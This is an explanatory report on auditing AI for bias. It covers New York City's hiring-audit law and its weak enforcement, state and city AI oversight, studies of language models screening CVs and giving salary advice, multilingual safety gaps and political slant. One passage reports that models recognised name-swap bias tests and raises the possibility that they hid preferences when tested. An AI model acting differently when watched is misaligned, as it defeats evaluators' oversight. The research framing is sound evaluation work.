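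Many audits also combine data from several employers that use the same software. This lets auditors measure smaller groups, but an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. A hiring tool may work well for one employer and badly for another with different jobs and a higher cut-off. In their research on disasters, Kroll and colleagues describe a similar mistake at Boeing, which argued that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 aircraft was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

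The worst audits were close to meaningless. Auditors are allowed to use invented "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the reports did. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually make a tool look fair to every group, however it would have scored real applicants.

The audits can't show whether bias has fallen either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, while others added new data or replaced the old data. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a change in the ratios came from a better tool or from different applicants. Some employers also put the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

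### Did anyone enforce the law?

In a December 2025 audit report, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. When auditors called the city's hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

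Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in strict enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's. They also report that the department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. One likely reason is bad telephone instructions. Another is that applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, as the Comptroller notes in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

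The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted its results. The department did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

The department took the names of the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it reviewed only companies that had published something. The review could therefore find flawed audits but not missing ones, and an employer that published nothing was less likely to attract attention than one that tried to comply and made a mistake.

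The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is fair, since checking a hiring tool properly takes time and technical skill. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that rarely looks for violations will seldom find any. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

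### AI in New York's own agencies

Governments in New York have had similar trouble managing their own systems. In April 2025, the Comptroller published an audit of four state agencies, which used AI for purposes such as monitoring prisoners, detecting licence fraud and assisting older people. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a summary by the algorithm-auditing company BABL AI, reports that the state had no inventory of its AI systems, little training for staff and inadequate safeguards. Each agency oversaw AI in its own way.

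The Comptroller examined New York City's agencies again in 2026. City & State (2026) reports that the city relied on agencies to declare which AI tools they used. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the office's annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools.

The record number is useful to anyone who wants to know what the city uses, but it is not evidence about bias, because the list could have grown through more honest reporting or because agencies bought more software. Neither audit set out to measure differences between groups, so neither can show whether bias rose or fell. The audits do show that many of the records needed to find out did not exist.

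Organisations can get better evidence of how bias has changed by continuing to use the same measure, as the hospital algorithm's manufacturer and the city of Amsterdam did. But each result came from close work on a single model, so neither shows that a general framework reduces bias.

New York could learn much more from its law if vendors kept a fixed set of past applications and ran each new version of a tool on them. Any change in the results would then have to come from the software. To find out whether the law had caused the change, researchers would also need to compare tools used in the city with similar ones used elsewhere. Introducing the law in some industries a year before others would have made the law's effect easier still to identify.

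### Why the same problems recur

Missing data is the most basic obstacle. Applicants leave questions blank, and New York lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The exclusions avoid unreliable figures, but in the audits collected for *Null Compliance* they removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly for indigenous groups. A sensible alternative would be to publish these ratios with a warning and combine several years of results.

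Audits leave out some characteristics because the rules do not require them. New York's audits do not cover age or disability, so they would have missed the fault in software used by iTutorGroup, a language-teaching company described in the Estonian handbook. The software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company had to pay $365,000 in compensation after a federal agency sued it.

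Organisations often can't inspect the AI systems they get from vendors. Most employers in New York lease their tools, but the law puts the duties on the employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. An auditor hired by the employer may have no access to the model or its training data. Participants in the Estonian trial had the same difficulty and asked for more examples of what to do when they couldn't change the model.

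The Estonian handbook's best advice is to act before buying. A public body can ask for test results and specify in the contract which age groups and languages the system has to work for, and how it should behave when no ideal model exists. After the purchase, its only options may be to add human checks or replace the whole product. A small town may still have to accept whatever a large vendor offers, so joint purchasing would probably help more than better forms.

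Organisations also decide for themselves what the rules cover. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by giving another criterion slightly more weight than the tool's score. News From The States reports that state agencies could reach different conclusions about which systems they must declare, and that a revised policy replaced "state entities" with "state agencies" without making clear whether it still covers bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway.

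A law that requires bias audits has to exempt some software, or employers would have to audit even harmless spreadsheets. But it could require any employer that considers its screening software exempt to file a short statement explaining why, and inspectors could check a sample of these statements. Writing one would take an honest employer perhaps an hour. An employer that filed neither an audit nor a statement would then either be using no screening software or be breaking the law.

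The last obstacle is that the people who find a problem often can't stop the project. The Estonian procedure deals with this better than New York's law, because it requires a named person to approve the system or withdraw it. But the handbook suggests that the service or project manager is well suited to take responsibility for the risk. That person controls the budget and knows the system, but may also have promised to deliver it by a set date. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles dedicated to safety.

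Organisations do sometimes cancel automated systems, and the Estonian handbook cites a survey that found 61 such cases in the public sector. The causes included technical faults, cost overruns, proven bias and public pressure, often in combination, so the survey doesn't show how many systems would have been cancelled because of bias alone. An internal assessor who wants to stop a biased system may have more success by also raising any delays and cost overruns.

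### What the records are good for

The best argument for this paperwork is that other people can use it later. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations because the companies had published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected the same scattered documents in a public dataset that lets anyone compare auditors and tools. One employer took down an audit with impact ratios below 0.8, but outsiders had already saved a copy.

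Records can also help people who go to court, because a rejected applicant's lawyer can start building a case from a published audit. Employers hide bad audits, which suggests that the records can hurt them.

The risk of a lawsuit also makes honest records less likely. An employer that publishes a ratio that suggests bias may be sued, while one that never tests for bias has nothing to disclose. Protecting employers from liability for what they publish would reduce this risk, but it would take evidence away from the applicants who need it most. California's rule, which lets courts take bias testing into account, seems better because it helps employers that find and fix a problem much more than those that find one and leave it unfixed.

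Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish it and keep the old versions. Employers could then no longer replace last year's results without anyone noticing. The Estonian workbooks are internal documents, so a similar public archive would need at least a summary of each one, listing the threats the team considered, the scores it expected after treatment and the name of the person who signed.

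## Does the process work for general-purpose models?

A CV-screening tool does one task, so an assessor can find out who applies, how often the tool makes mistakes and what the consequences are. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can screen CVs, but it can also write a bedtime story, explain a blood test or help someone ask for a pay rise. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks.

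### No fixed use and no known population

The probability and severity of a harm depend on what people use a system for. A model that tends to assume engineers are men might lead a recruiter to reject a woman for a job, but do no noticeable harm when a novelist uses it. The model's developer doesn't know whether a given request will come from a recruiter or a novelist.

Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general model without defined operating conditions, because it has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a method from self-driving cars, whose makers describe the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. An employer could specify that a model ranks English-language CVs for warehouse jobs, using one version of the model and one fixed prompt (the instructions it receives), and that a recruiter reads the top half. The employer could then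 count applicants and errors as it would for any other tool. The results would apply only under those conditions, so the employer would need to test again if it changed the prompt.

Software can help work out which risks matter for a given use. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a program that searches the web for evidence that a type of risk is relevant to a given use. It classified 283 of 320 examples correctly. But it treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk, so it could dismiss a bias that nobody has studied. Tirupathi and colleagues leave the final judgement to people, because calling a risk relevant means making a hypothetical claim about harm, and equally well-informed experts can disagree about it.

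The AI Act partly avoids the problem by classifying the model itself instead of its uses. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor indicator of bias, because a much smaller model could do more discriminatory harm than one above the threshold if it screened half a country's job applicants.

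### What the developer and the deployer can each see

Often one company develops the model, a second builds a hiring product on it, and an employer uses the product. Each has some of the information needed to estimate a bias risk.

| Information | Model developer | Product company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learned from | Yes | Seldom | No |
| The prompt used for screening | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes |
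| When the model changes | Yes | If the developer announces it | If the product company passes it on |
| Who applies and who gets the job | No | Partly | Yes |

The AI Act requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can do and where it falls short. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even though it may never have seen the training data. An employer that asks an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs can take on the same duties, probably without realising it.

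Bogdanov and colleagues accept that an organisation may be unable to assess its system by technical means alone. They also note that many officials use general-purpose tools individually before their employer has an AI strategy. The employer's risk register will therefore not include this use.

When someone at home asks a chatbot for advice, there is no deployer. Only the developer could assess the risk, and the EU's code of practice does not always require this.

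### What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually report bias as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also be bad at reasoning.

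Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. On average, rankings by BBQ accuracy had a correlation 0.15 higher with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve its BBQ score by making its model better at reasoning, without making it less prejudiced. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

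Another benchmark has almost the opposite problem, because a model with more information about real inequality may score worse. The model has to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details such as their race, gender and education, and the benchmark lowers its score for differences between groups. Desai and colleagues also found that tests of race and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. They caution that bias may be several different things, in which case we should expect some disagreement between good tests.

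Even a perfect benchmark would not give an employer a risk estimate. If a model answers 3% of the questions wrongly, the employer cannot convert that into a number of rejected applicants, because it will never ask its hiring tool benchmark questions such as who is strong. The score is not tied to an exposed population or to a harm that could be rated for severity.

### Does measured bias predict unequal treatment?

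A benchmark could still be useful if models with worse scores also treated people less equally in real tasks. Researchers test this with correlations, where 1 means the two measures rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. In an early test, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared associations inside language software with errors in applications and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.

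*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three benchmark-style tests of gender stereotypes about jobs with three tasks that were more realistic: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on every benchmark-style test. In nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, it was the least biased only twice, fewer than the three times expected by chance. Results from the realistic tasks did not agree much with each other either.

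A newer paper, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. The models first guessed how prestigious a university each person had attended, and seven gave significantly higher guesses for the elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the elite surnames made practically no difference to the scores. In the other three, they gave no consistent advantage.

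The correlation between the two kinds of bias was 0.201 across the eight models and 0.065 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. The first figure is very uncertain because it is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The models also showed little unequal treatment to predict. The experiment is better evidence that a model can encode a stereotype without acting on it than that stereotypes and unequal treatment are never related.

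Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found a much stronger link. They asked four models who the pronoun referred to in sentences such as one where a physician hires a secretary because "he" is busy. The gender leanings in the models' internal word probabilities correlated strongly (at least 0.94) with those in their written answers. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that many earlier studies found no link because they used different measures for the two things they compared.

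However, this experiment used the same sentences for both measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured the internal bias on a different set of sentences. The correlation disappeared, with one measure explaining only 2.5% of the variation in the other. A model's leanings therefore seem fairly stable when the question stays the same, but they are a poor guide to how it will answer a different question, which is what matters to an employer.

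### Language models as recruiters

A more direct test is to give a model the real task and change only the applicant's apparent group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used about 6,000 real American job adverts and 24,024 invented pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

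OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names for interviews 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black names. In a large field experiment with human recruiters, the gap was 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The oldest model also favoured men, while most newer ones favoured women.

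Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but their comparison includes only one earlier model. A gap in favour of black applicants is also a bias, and a white applicant who loses an interview because of it suffers the same harm.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests and made 36 planned comparisons between groups. None was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Ratings for black job applicants were slightly higher, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which is in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' result.

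The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their names. When a model ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained about 0.11 of a place. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically would therefore give the same surnames an advantage every time, and common initials differ between ethnic groups.

The models could also recognize when they were being tested. When they were shown one application under four names, they always ranked the four equally, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings don't prove that they were hiding a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed the names with applications of different quality, the models described only 2% of the requests as bias tests.

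An employer can copy much of this method. It could take past CVs from both strong and weak applicants, swap the names, and run the CVs through the prompt it actually uses. It should also add a known penalty for one group to some of the results and check that the test can detect it. Otherwise, the employer can't tell whether a result of "no bias" means that there is no bias or that the test missed it.

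In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs, varying the apparent gender and ethnicity but not the work history, education or skills. They had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested both versions with the same wording, so that only names, titles and pronouns differed. Where these had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. Removing names from CVs would therefore leave much of the gap in place.

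### Language models as advisers

Models that treat applicants equally may still give them unequal advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, with an average difference ranging from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

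The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women than for men, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts did not mention family. The differences closely followed 500 Americans' ratings of which terms suit a traditional breadwinner or caregiver.

Born and colleagues did not measure what people do with such advice. Some will ignore it, and an employer may refuse the higher figure anyway. But a woman who asks for less is unlikely to be offered more, and she cannot know what the chatbot would have told a man. Nobody has rejected her, so an audit of hiring decisions would not reveal the lost pay.

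Other differences are harder to classify as harm. For the same symptoms, the models in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tended to advise non-white users to seek medical attention more often. That advice could save the life of someone who is ill but waste the time and money of someone who isn't. An assessor couldn't tell which group is worse off without knowing what the right advice was.

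The bias measured in GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, depends heavily on the task. The model treated men and women alike in Gao and colleagues' screening test but advised men to ask for more money in Born and colleagues' experiment. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), testing its decisions would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same groups from testing its sentence completions. All seven models in that study also showed more stereotyping on kinds of bias with fewer benchmarks. One explanation is that developers fix what they can measure, which would leave people affected by less-studied biases, such as caste bias, with less protection.

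Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several such prompts, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

### Safeguards in different languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many companies add a separate filter to catch harmful answers. If these safeguards work worse in Swahili than in English, the same product protects Swahili speakers less. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in well-resourced ones, even when the user meant no harm.

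Newer models have improved a lot. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports that the difference is now within one percentage point for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were weaker in English than in the less-resourced languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) still found slightly weaker safeguards outside English, and the gap depended on the type of harm.

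The separate filters may now be the larger problem. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that they score best in English and do not perform as well in African languages. A company could choose a model that is equally safe in English and an African language, then add a filter that protects mainly English speakers. The model's developer would not see this gap, and the company would find it only by testing in the languages its customers use.

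### NIST's profile and a catalogue of risks

In July 2024, NIST published a profile that applies its risk management framework to generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). One of the 12 risks the profile lists is "harmful bias or homogenization". The definition, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI risks, includes the amplification of existing biases and differences in performance "between sub-groups or languages", so it covers weaker safeguards in Swahili as well as stereotypes.

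Homogenisation means that outputs become too similar. A model that tells every child the same story treats nobody differently, so ISO/IEC's definition of bias would not cover it. NIST includes homogenisation when it is undesired and skews the outputs, which may then be wrong, lead to bad decisions or amplify harmful biases. Homogenisation is particularly relevant to general-purpose models because hiring tools from different companies can use the same model, and may therefore wrongly reject the same applicants.

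Like the framework itself, the profile is voluntary and sets no limit for bias. Gipiškis and colleagues offer a more detailed checklist of possible sources of risk and ways to manage them at each stage, from collecting data to monitoring a released model. They put the text in the public domain so that standards writers can copy it.

The most useful addition from Gipiškis and colleagues is to count weaknesses in tests and safeguards as sources of risk. A company could then list "our bias benchmark mostly measures reasoning" in its risk register and assign someone to find a better one. The catalogue does not rate how likely or severe each risk is, because that depends on the situation. Gipiškis and colleagues say that deciding what is acceptable is arguably the hardest step for general-purpose models. It takes moral as well as technical judgement, and they think neither the safety team nor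 its managers should make that judgement alone.

### Political slant

For chatbots, "bias" can also mean favouring one side in politics. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests for this in late 2025, and the US government now requires neutrality in the language models it buys. Anthropic's test gives the model matching requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy, and compares how well the model helps with each. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the name in a sentence, such as that of a politician or media outlet, and measures how the model's judgement shifts.

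Swapping names is a good test for bias in CV screening because two people with identical qualifications deserve the same answer. But politicians and newspapers have track records, and a model that rates a careful newspaper as more reliable than a careless one is not necessarily biased in an objectionable way. A difference in how a model treats political parties is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a difference in how it treats equally qualified job applicants.

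The harm test fits some kinds of political slant. If a model writes a good speech for one party's campaigner and refuses to help the other's, the second campaigner gets worse service. The EU's Charter also prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. A false statement about a candidate's policies can harm the candidate and mislead voters, whichever side it favours.

The test works much less well for a slight slant in tone. The slant may not harm any individual reader, and people will disagree about whether moving a thousand voters slightly to the left is harmful. There is still a reasonable case for counting the slant as a harm, because a single company could influence millions of people who only wanted help with an essay. NIST's definition of risk could include this as a harm to society, but Guide 51's would not.

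A developer could list unequal help, false statements and unwanted persuasion as separate risks. It can measure unequal help with paired requests and false statements by checking facts. For unwanted persuasion, it would also need to measure how much its model changes people's opinions, which it cannot do by testing the model's answers alone.
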